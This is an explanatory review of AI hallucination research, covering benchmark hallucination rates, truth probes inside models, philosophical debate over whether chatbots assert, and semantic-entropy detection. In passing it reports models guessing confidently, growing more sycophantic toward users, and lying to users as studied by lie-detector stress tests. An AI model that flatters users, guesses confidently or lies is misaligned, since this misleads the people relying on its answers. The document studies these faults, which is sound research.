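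The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. So when Sol lacked the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one, while Astra did so about half the time. Astra's accuracy was also 4 percentage points higher, so its lower rate did not come simply from answering less.

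According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% with Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the score that penalises errors stayed level. Grading that counts only right answers would have shown an improvement. The figures don't show why the model changed, but Kalai and colleagues would expect this pattern from a model that guesses more.

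These tests record whether a model answered and whether it was right, but not its confidence, so they measure calibration only indirectly. Older evidence suggests that post-training can harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements from 2023, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a study that tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 widely cited traits of language models, using the original prompts. Nearly half the traits had mostly disappeared, and the newer models almost never cited sources that don't exist. They also approved of users' preferences more often. This fits the view that training removes faults people can easily catch and strengthens habits they like, though the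 study measured the changes, not their causes.

Tests with everyday questions similarly suggest that models are mostly right but poor at signalling when they aren't. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-known false claims. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and 2022 on others.

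Gemini made one of its errors using a mostly sound method. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210, but this figure still included the arrivals on 1 August. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, considers the main problem to be that the chatbots gave right, outdated and wrong answers with the same confidence.

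## Does anything inside a model stand for true and false?

When a chatbot gives right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, a reader can't tell them apart by their wording, but the activity inside the model might differ. If something in the network marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, researchers could compare that mark with what the model writes. This matters for honesty, because a model can be honest or dishonest only if what it writes can differ from what it represents as true.

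Researchers can look for such a difference in a model's answers alone, as Ren and colleagues did. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise treats the answer an assistant gives consistently when it has no reason to lie as its "default belief", and counts a later answer that contradicts this belief as a lie. This method works less well for a model that developers have trained to give everybody the same false answer, since that answer would count as its belief.

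*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends looking inside the model instead. Economists can find out what people believe by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers with a model's parameters can record every number in the network while it processes a sentence, far more than any brain scan shows about a person.

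### How to build a truth probe

Researchers usually look for a representation of truth with a probe, like the ones that recovered the board from Othello-GPT. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, and labelled each one true or false. About half were true.

They then ran the statements through a language model. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. Researchers usually record the list for the last token, because only that list can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives these numbers but not the words, and training adjusts it until its output matches the labels.

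Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network. Most later probes are linear, which means that they only weight the numbers and add them up:

p = σ(w · h), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the list of numbers for the statement, usually after subtracting the average over all statements, and w is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The function σ turns the total into a figure between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and 2 gives 0.88. Researchers call w a truth direction, meaning a direction in the space of possible activity with true statements further along it than false ones. A simpler way to find one is to subtract the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones.

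The important test uses a topic absent from the probe's training data. If a probe trained on statements about cities and inventions can also sort statements about animals as true or false, it must be using something the topics share. A common measure of success, the AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

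A probe might also create the pattern it seems to find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by replacing the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals. All four scored 1.0 with the trained parameters, so the pattern came from the model's training.

### Early results and the word "not"

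In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without any labels. They paired each statement with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained the probe to minimise

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probe's output for the plain statement and p₋ its output for the negation. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would cost 0.25, whereas outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 cost only 0.0001. A model that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false, so Burns and colleagues hoped that a probe with a low loss would have found the model's own marks for true and false.

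Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while answering that it was false. However, accuracy was only 62% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same general design as today's chatbots. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found truth directions by a simpler method, subtracting averages. Altering a model's activity along such a direction also changed its answers about whether statements were true.

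In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, the two philosophers who later proposed the standards for belief, tested Burns's method and Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows how often probes like Azaria and Mitchell's were right when given activity from layer 56 of the model's 60 layers.

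| Statements tested | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, on a topic left out of training | 82% | 77% |
| Negated, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37% | 46% |
| Negated, after training on the plain versions and on negated statements about the other topic | 57% | 63% |

Accuracy in the middle row is below chance. Burns's method also did poorly, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, its probe gave plain statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. The probe satisfied the method's formula simply by detecting the word "not".

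Adding negations to the training data would solve only this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the remaining statements, truth correlates with many other properties. A probe could score well by tracking whether a statement is true and easy to check online, whether scientists accept it, or whether most Westerners believe it. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may label a cow on a beach as a camel.

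Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who makes excellent predictions about share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. Those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own bad forecasts. Similarly, to know whether a probe has found a belief, we need to know how the model uses the information the probe detects.

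### Larger models and harder sentences

Bao and colleagues suspected that the trouble with negation came from the model rather than the probe. They trained simple probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the post-trained version of the 70B model. Since the probes and the statements stayed the same, the difference presumably came from the models, and only the more capable ones represented truth consistently.

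Success here meant any AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar because guessing would score 0.5. But *Social Priors* (2026) reports a perfect 1.0 for Qwen3-32B on both plain and negated statements, using a method that accounts for negation when fitting the direction.

Bao and colleagues also tried using a probe to filter a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, and 55% of its answers were right. When they kept only the answers that the probe classed as true, about 80% of the total, accuracy rose to 64%. These figures imply that about four in five of the discarded answers were wrong, but also that nearly two thirds of all the wrong answers were kept.

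Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer another reason negation causes trouble. They trained probes at every layer of four models with between two and nine billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one.

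We would expect this if the early layers encoded whether two names belong together, regardless of the word "not". A probe would then label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Australia" false. By the middle layers, probes trained on sentences without "not" also classified the negated ones correctly. The early layers alone might suggest that the model had merely learned which words go together, but the middle layers provide evidence that it also represents what the sentence claims about them.

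Probes had other limits on harder sentences. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sentences of this kind scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes for arithmetic worked well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and much less well on sums with two or three operations.

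Some of these failures may be weak evidence about how the model represents truth. The researchers recorded activity after the network had processed the sentence once, before it could write out any working. A person who only glanced at (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 might not yet know whether it was true either. But the score of 0.82 shows that the recorded activity contained some information about whether the five-city sentences were true, in a form that the other probe could not use.

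The wording around a statement also affected the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence about a city, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Yet the question made truth directions more alike across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. With it, the figure was 1.0. Perhaps a model assesses a statement more thoroughly when prompted to do so. A probe fitted to bare statements could then give wrong results when the model is answering questions.

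### Neither true nor false

A probe with two categories has to classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue for a third category, for cases where the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. This category describes the model's knowledge and doesn't imply that some facts about the world are neither true nor false.

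It is hard to know what a model has never learned, so the researchers included invented things in some of their statements. The statements about cities included "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true), "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false) and "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" (neither). The researchers wrote similar statements about medicines and the meanings of words, and tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

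They trained separate probes to detect true, false and neither, then combined the three scores into probabilities. Unlike most probes, theirs used every token in the sentence, because the word that makes a statement true or false, such as the country in a statement about where Riga is, may not come last. This probe carried over to new topics better than the alternatives. Two-category probes, even when allowed to abstain, often confidently classed statements about invented cities as true or false. Asking the models directly didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, called too many statements false.

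Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for true and false were not exact opposites. They got 1.93 on a measure that gives 1 if two directions lie along a single line and 2 if they are at right angles. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one scale.

The probes' training could produce this result by itself, though. The probe for "true" had to separate true statements from both false ones and statements about invented things, and the probe for "false" had to separate false statements from both other groups. Suppose true and false are two ends of one scale, and statements about invented things differ from both in some further way. Each probe would then tilt away from the invented group, and their directions would no longer be opposite. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a third signal than for truth and falsehood lying on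 different lines.

The third signal might indicate that a name is unfamiliar, rather than that the model lacks the information to judge whether a statement is true. A person's name may appear hundreds of times in a model's training text without the model learning that person's birthday. A statement that gives a date for the birthday would then belong in the third category, even though the name is familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented cases need further checks against more natural ones.

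### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something in a model counts as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know. Similarly, when we interpret a speaker of an unfamiliar language, we assume that she is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Probes on capable models meet this standard for simple facts about cities or animals. But Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture a mixture of what is true and what people widely accept. Testing them on popular myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, would help to separate the two, because a probe that scored the myth as false would have to be tracking more than popularity.

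Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probes of 2022 and 2023 failed this requirement, but more recent results on negation are much better. Bao's probes also carried over from single statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though on some topics they did clearly worse with "or".

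Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, so that researchers can use a probe where they don't already know the answers. The evidence is mixed. A probe trained on sums could sort true statements about cities from false ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities could barely do so for lists of five. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly practical. If researchers knew which layer to examine for each kind of sentence, a representation that now looks scattered might prove uniform enough.

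The last standard is use, which the uncle's forecasts failed. The model must rely on the representation when it produces text, as one relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's experiment is evidence of use. Sturgeon and colleagues also cite work by Kenneth Li and others, who made models more truthful by shifting their activity along such a direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activity along their "true" direction just before the word that would make a statement true or false. This affected the probability of the correct word more than that of a random alternative, by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the direction found by subtracting averages.

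These interventions test only part of what a belief does. Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry will agree when asked and will also take one when it rains. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test in which a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to somebody going out in the rain. If researchers shifted the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be much stronger evidence of belief. They note that nobody has comprehensive tests like this across many subjects.

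Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer in a dialogue, then left the probe unchanged while the user replied. The probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. The probe may therefore show what the model has settled on, which is closer to belief than to truth. But a lie detector needs a reading that stays the same when the model gives in to a user without being persuaded.

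*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on cases in which the model followed its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions called for. Such a probe can fail even when a better one could still find the truth in the model's activity.

So the word "belief" suits a capable model's representation of Paris's location better than its representation of how many cities in a list are German. Most of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Truth directions may be more consistent in the leading models, if Bao and colleagues are right that consistency increases as models improve, but these studies don't test those models.

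### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) shows that behaviour can offer more evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. The paper tests whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

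They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model had a patient's details, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it had the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and the unknown fact was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it had to forecast which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

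Each case came with 16 questions. Three called for the probability of the unknown fact, as a number, as a range and in words such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 called for a decision. One was whether to screen the patient, or the equivalent in the other domains. The remaining 12 were four decision problems, each put in three ways. In one problem, for example, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, decide whether to accept a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise, or decide whether to screen when missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In all three versions, anyone maximising the expected result should switch from no to yes at a probability of 20%.

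Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision depended on the degree of belief z as follows:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β · log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

The constants α and β can differ between questions. Together they set the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β sets how sharply its answers switch around that point. With a switching point of 20% and a β of 2, a model would answer yes 16% of the time when its degree of belief, z, was 0.1, half the time when z was 0.2 and 94% of the time when z was 0.5. Requiring β to be positive rules out a model that becomes less likely to screen patients as its degree of belief that they are ill rises.

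Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. As with the AUROC, guessing gives 0.5.

The most capable of the nine models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones did much worse. For the best models, predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the constants on two of the domains and tested them on the third, or did the same with the three ways of presenting a decision. Replacing z with two numbers didn't improve the predictions. The researchers also didn't need to ask so many questions, because for the best models the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers.

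The weaker models' decisions also depended on how the choice was presented. They often needed a higher probability before saying yes to a bet than to an equivalent screening decision. Smolin and Wilder still think these models have something like degrees of belief but don't convert them into decisions consistently.

They also examined whether a degree of belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single run of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. This supports Goldstein's suggestion that each conversation contains its own agent, though runs of the same model still tended to agree.

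Treating the best models as rational believers predicted their answers well, even in a domain not used to fit the constants. So an interpretationist would ascribe degrees of belief to those models, at least about questions like these, but would hesitate to do so for the weaker ones.

One objection is that a simple kidney-risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would also pass the kidney part of the test perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator does nothing else, while the models handled patients, games and experiments from ordinary descriptions. The test also measures consistency more than accuracy, so a model that was consistently wrong about werewolves could do well.

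A representationalist would say the main question is still open, because Smolin and Wilder calculated z from the models' answers and did not look for it in the network. They would want to find an internal state that encodes z, then change it and see whether the stated probability, the screening decision and the bet all change together. Experiments with truth directions have done something like this for simple facts, with one or two kinds of output. Smolin and Wilder's questions would make a good test for a broader attempt, because they specify what such a state ought to do.

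### Do models have propositions at all?

Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that language models hallucinate mainly because they don't represent propositions. A proposition is what a sentence states, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" state the same one. Propositions, rather than individual words, are true or false. According to Mácha, a model has a vector for each token but none for each proposition, so truth can't guide what it writes. Models also lack a reliable guide to which statements in their training text are true, but Mácha treats this as a separate problem that would remain even if models could represent propositions properly.

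The best evidence for this view comes from attempts to correct models. One model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After researchers altered it to answer "Windhoek", it became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. By contrast, correcting one entry in a database doesn't change the others. Mácha proposes building models in which each basic proposition has its own vector. The idea was inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein's early philosophy, in which basic propositions are independent of one another.

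Research on probes suggests that models can distinguish truth from falsity, at least when the statements are simple and the models are capable. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, which is that they can't. Bao and colleagues also found a clear truth direction at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained. That finding is evidence against Mácha's further claim that any representation of facts in a model's middle layers comes from post-training and later editing.

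Mácha concedes that models represent propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, so the complaint is only about how models store them. Spreading propositions out may well make facts harder to correct one at a time, as the example of Namibia suggests, but it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Nobody expects to find a separate neuron for each thing a person believes, and none of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards requires a separate vector for each proposition.

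The argument also relies on Davidson's requirement that a believer be largely right about the world. Mácha claims that models hallucinate too much to meet it. This was more plausible of early chatbots than of current ones, which answered most of Full Fact's questions correctly. Where the errors occur also matters, because we can easily interpret a person who is wrong about strangers' birthdays but right about rain, chairs and capital cities.

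Separate vectors would not stop a model from inventing birthdays either. A model with no vector for somebody's birthday would still produce a date if its training had rewarded guessing. Mácha accepts that representing propositions properly is only one step towards preventing hallucination. The third signal that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found suggests another. If that signal marks missing knowledge, it may already be present when a model makes up a date, and developers could train the model to say that it doesn't know.

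## Is a sampled sentence an assertion?

Even if a model represents "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and then writes that sentence, it may not be asserting it. A parrot can say the same true sentence, and a dictionary can print it as an example under "capital", without anyone vouching for it.

Philosophers use "assertion" for the act of vouching for a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the modern idea to Gottlob Frege, who separated a sentence's content from what a speaker does with it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. If language models never assert anything, they can't lie or be honest, however accurate their sentences are.

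### What a speaker does in asserting something

Frege thought of an assertion as the outward sign of a judgement. Liars assert things they don't believe, though, so later versions of this account hold only that the speaker represents herself as believing what she says. The right sense of "represents" is hard to specify, because an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage does something similar without asserting it. Anyone who thinks the assistant is a character will have the same worry about its sentences. On this account, a chatbot must at least be capable of belief to assert anything. The evidence from probes and decisions makes it easier to grant that a chatbot has beliefs about simple facts than about hard ones.

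Other philosophers explain assertion by its consequences. For Charles Sanders Peirce, a speaker who asserts something accepts a penalty if it turns out to be false. Robert Brandom adds that she must defend the claim or take it back if someone challenges it, and that her listeners may repeat it on her authority. A chatbot is good at the outward behavior, such as giving reasons for "Canberra" or withdrawing "Sydney" when a user objects, but it is less clear what penalty it could accept.

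Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that you must assert something only if you know it. A speaker who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, because the rule still applies to her. Part of his evidence is that it seems wrong to tell a lottery player flatly "Your ticket did not win" based only on the odds, however long they are. Rival rules require truth, justification or belief instead of knowledge. The most recent experiments with ordinary speakers favour justification, since most people accept a claim made on good evidence even if it turns out to be false.

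The choice of rule matters for models. A creationist teacher might tell her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she knows the scientific evidence supports it. Many people think she asserts this properly, even though she doesn't believe it. If they are right, a model might not need to believe a sentence to assert it properly. But the rule might not apply to a model at all, just as the rules of chess don't apply to a cat that knocks over a bishop.

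Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that the rules of assertion apply to something only if the people it talks to can sanction it and its sentences have the function of describing the world. A model with only pretraining fails the second requirement, but one that developers have trained further to be correct may meet it. They think neither kind of model can be sanctioned, because a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after it receives enough complaints through a button. People can keep track of its reliability and it responds to their complaints, but losing its reputation does it no harm, and nobody thinks it makes assertions.

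### Halfway to asserting

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions. People keep using chatbots partly because the answers are informative, so the purpose of the answers is arguably to inform. Chatbots also switch between apparently different acts, such as asking, warning and telling a story, and we object to a false sentence in a factual answer but not in a story. Chatbots can also explain their claims, and they usually avoid contradicting themselves in the next sentence.

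Williams and Bayne take the objections just as seriously. On these objections, an asserter should understand her words, be able to have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what her listener thinks, and be subject to the rules of assertion. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* that models can't understand other minds, because mental states cause behaviour and models can't learn causal relations. That last claim is doubtful, since Pietsch and others give reasons to think that models pick up some causal structure from text.

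One compromise treats the chatbot as a proxy. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, she speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is his. The same account fits a police department that endorses in advance every fine its software issues. It doesn't fit an ordinary chatbot, because no person decided to say the particular sentence it produces or even knew the sentence would appear. Another compromise is Mallory's view that we only pretend that chatbots assert things. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with calculators, which would differ only in being worse props for the pretence.

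They prefer to compare chatbots with toddlers. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "Zoo!" She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires. They call what she does proto-assertion, which stands to assertion as toddling does to walking, and they think chatbots are proto-asserters with a different mix of abilities. For instance, researchers have found internal states that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and can start or stop the task by altering those states. The states function partly as intentions do. The self-calibrating thermometer has too few of the relevant features to be a proto-asserter.

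It seems wrong to insist on an exact moment when a child begins to assert things, and the same may be true of machines. But calling a chatbot a proto-asserter doesn't tell a user which of an asserter's abilities it has, and she needs to know that to decide whether to rely on a particular answer. A chatbot may be far better than a toddler at defending a claim about Canberra, but no better at bearing the consequences if the claim is false.

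### The airport loudspeaker

A bolder defence holds that the missing attitudes don't matter. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the gate number either way. We could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and leave open whether any belief or intention lies behind it. On this view, passengers can learn from the announcement because a reliable process connects it with the information.

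Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, accepts that arguments about the concept of belief can't defeat this defence, but offers a different objection. When assertion works as it should, the speaker gives her word as part of a shared effort. She takes her listener's goal into account and acts on it, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. This respect has to be mutual. If you are doing your part in our conversation and I walk off while you are mid-sentence, I treat you unfairly and owe you an apology. But a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user, so it wasn't cooperating and can't have asserted anything.

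Almotahari argues that calling a model's output "quasi-assertion" doesn't help. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it. If it doesn't, then quasi-assertion is a different way of passing on knowledge from assertion, perhaps closer to an animal's alarm call than to giving one's word.

The argument's weak step is its inference from what we owe a chatbot to what the chatbot can do. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh the listener's goal properly and act accordingly. A system might have that disposition even if we owe it nothing, because nothing we do can hurt it. Almotahari accepts that we can respect a small child in conversation without being owed respect in return, but says that such exchanges aren't fully cooperative, since we don't expect small children to hint at more than they say. We do expect this of chatbots. If a user asks where a conference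 will be and the chatbot answers "Somewhere in Canada", the user will naturally infer that it has no more precise information.

Almotahari also concludes that a speaker who can't use the difference between true and false to get things right for her listener doesn't understand what it is for a sentence to be true. In the same way, someone who can sort finished chess positions into wins and losses, but doesn't know that players try to win, doesn't understand winning. Almotahari offers this as a challenge, not a proof. It depends on the same doubtful step. Whether or not we owe a model courtesy, it seems to be using the difference between true and false if it reliably corrects its answers to suit the user's question.

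### Who answers for a false sentence?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the people involved can be accountable. They decide whether an output is correct, whether it counts as a reason for anything, and what to do about it. A model contributes sentences to this practice without taking on any commitments, and a more capable model would not take on any either. No test of behaviour could show otherwise, because having a commitment depends on one's place among people who hold one another to account. Similarly, examining a banknote's paper alone cannot show that it is legal tender.

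No experiment on models could refute this view, but it implies that changing our practices could matter more than changing the models. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the standing to make assertions.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks that leaving responsibility with people doesn't cover every case. Suppose an assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, but 8 pm is the time in Hong Kong, and she misses the film. A person who had told her this would owe her in particular an explanation. The company didn't choose the sentence and couldn't have predicted it, so it isn't clear that the company told her anything. The assistant may write "I apologize!", but it doesn't seem able to owe her an apology. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our idea of responsibility, and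 prefers the second.

A third answer is that the company is responsible without having asserted anything. The maker of a faulty thermometer may owe its customers a refund, although it never told any of them that they had a fever. This answer would allow the user to be compensated for her loss. It would also mean that nobody told her when the film started, which is odd but not obviously wrong.

### Seventy Canberras and twenty-five Sydneys

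All these accounts assume that we can say what the model asserted, if it asserted anything. Sampling makes this harder. Suppose a hundred people ask the same model for the capital of Australia, with only the random numbers differing between runs, and 70 get "Canberra", 25 get "Sydney" and 5 get "Melbourne".

Perhaps the speaker is the whole distribution, and it is about 70% confident in Canberra. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) gives reasons for caution. Users can change the proportions by changing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, but presumably they can't change what the model believes that way. Even if we avoided this by always using a temperature of 1 and excluding nothing, we would need a reason to think the proportions measure confidence. They might instead reflect how many people wrote "Sydney" in the training text.

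*Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes a more direct measure of a model's confidence. To measure its confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital, one asks it whether this is so and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the model's confidence is 0.75. But the remaining 0.2 may belong to words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express a degree of confidence, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* finds no obvious way to combine them with "yes" and "no". Rewording the question can also change the result.

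A person who is 70% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra will say "Canberra, I think". If she were asked a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier occasions, she would presumably say it every time, because it is always her best guess. She wouldn't say "Sydney" on 25 of them. The model is more like someone whose memory fluctuates, so that on some days "Sydney" seems right to her and she sincerely asserts something false.

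Whether the unlucky answer is a lie, a slip or an error then depends on what made it likely and what the model writes next. A liar says "Sydney" for the effect it will have, whereas here a random draw selected the word. If "Sydney" became much more likely whenever the user hoped to hear it, we would have better grounds for calling it a lie. The draw resembles a slip, in which a speaker means to say one word and says another, because the network ranked "Canberra" first. But a person who slips will usually correct herself when asked to repeat the answer, while a model may continue as if "Sydney" were correct and recommend hotels near Sydney Harbour. In that case the answer is better described as an error.

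We can test this by challenging both answers, as Sturgeon and colleagues challenged their historical characters. If the model withdraws "Sydney" but stands by "Canberra", the first answer was more like a slip. If it defends both equally well, its position is in effect settled separately in each conversation.

This supports Goldstein's view that each conversation has its own speaker. A user can challenge a claim only in the conversation where it appeared, and the other 99 answers don't commit anyone to anything she has read. The drawback is that two such speakers can disagree about Australia merely because of a random number.

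But the distribution still matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the answer, because even a user who gets "Canberra" has been a little lucky. If Williamson is right about lotteries, the model should have answered "probably Canberra" instead of flatly naming either city.

### Turning the spread into a warning

A user who gets one answer can't see this spread, but software can ask the question many times and measure it. The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording and still agree. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method that deals with this, called semantic entropy. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, the method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how spread out the groups are. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple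 formula based on counts:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, H is 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.15, or about 0.75. If half the Canberra answers read "Canberra" and half "It's Canberra", counting the two wordings as different answers would raise H to 1.23, although the model was no less consistent about the city. *HalluScan* also divides H by its largest possible value, log 100 for a hundred answers, to get a score between 0 and 1.

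| A hundred answers | H | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All "Canberra" | 0 | 0 |
| 70 "Canberra", 25 "Sydney", 5 "Melbourne" | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| A different birthday every time | 4.61 | 1 |
| All "Sydney" | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the method's main limitation, which is that a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. *HalluScan* nevertheless takes low entropy to suggest that an answer is factually grounded. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully describes the method as detecting confabulation, the kind of hallucination in which a model makes up an answer. The method should therefore catch many invented birthdays but miss a popular misconception. It works on new questions as well as familiar ones.

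The score also depends on the settings. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy for Australia's capital from 0.75 to 0.38, even though the model is unchanged. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that small disturbances to a model can change the probabilities a lot, so it recommends adjusting how much confidence to place in the warning.

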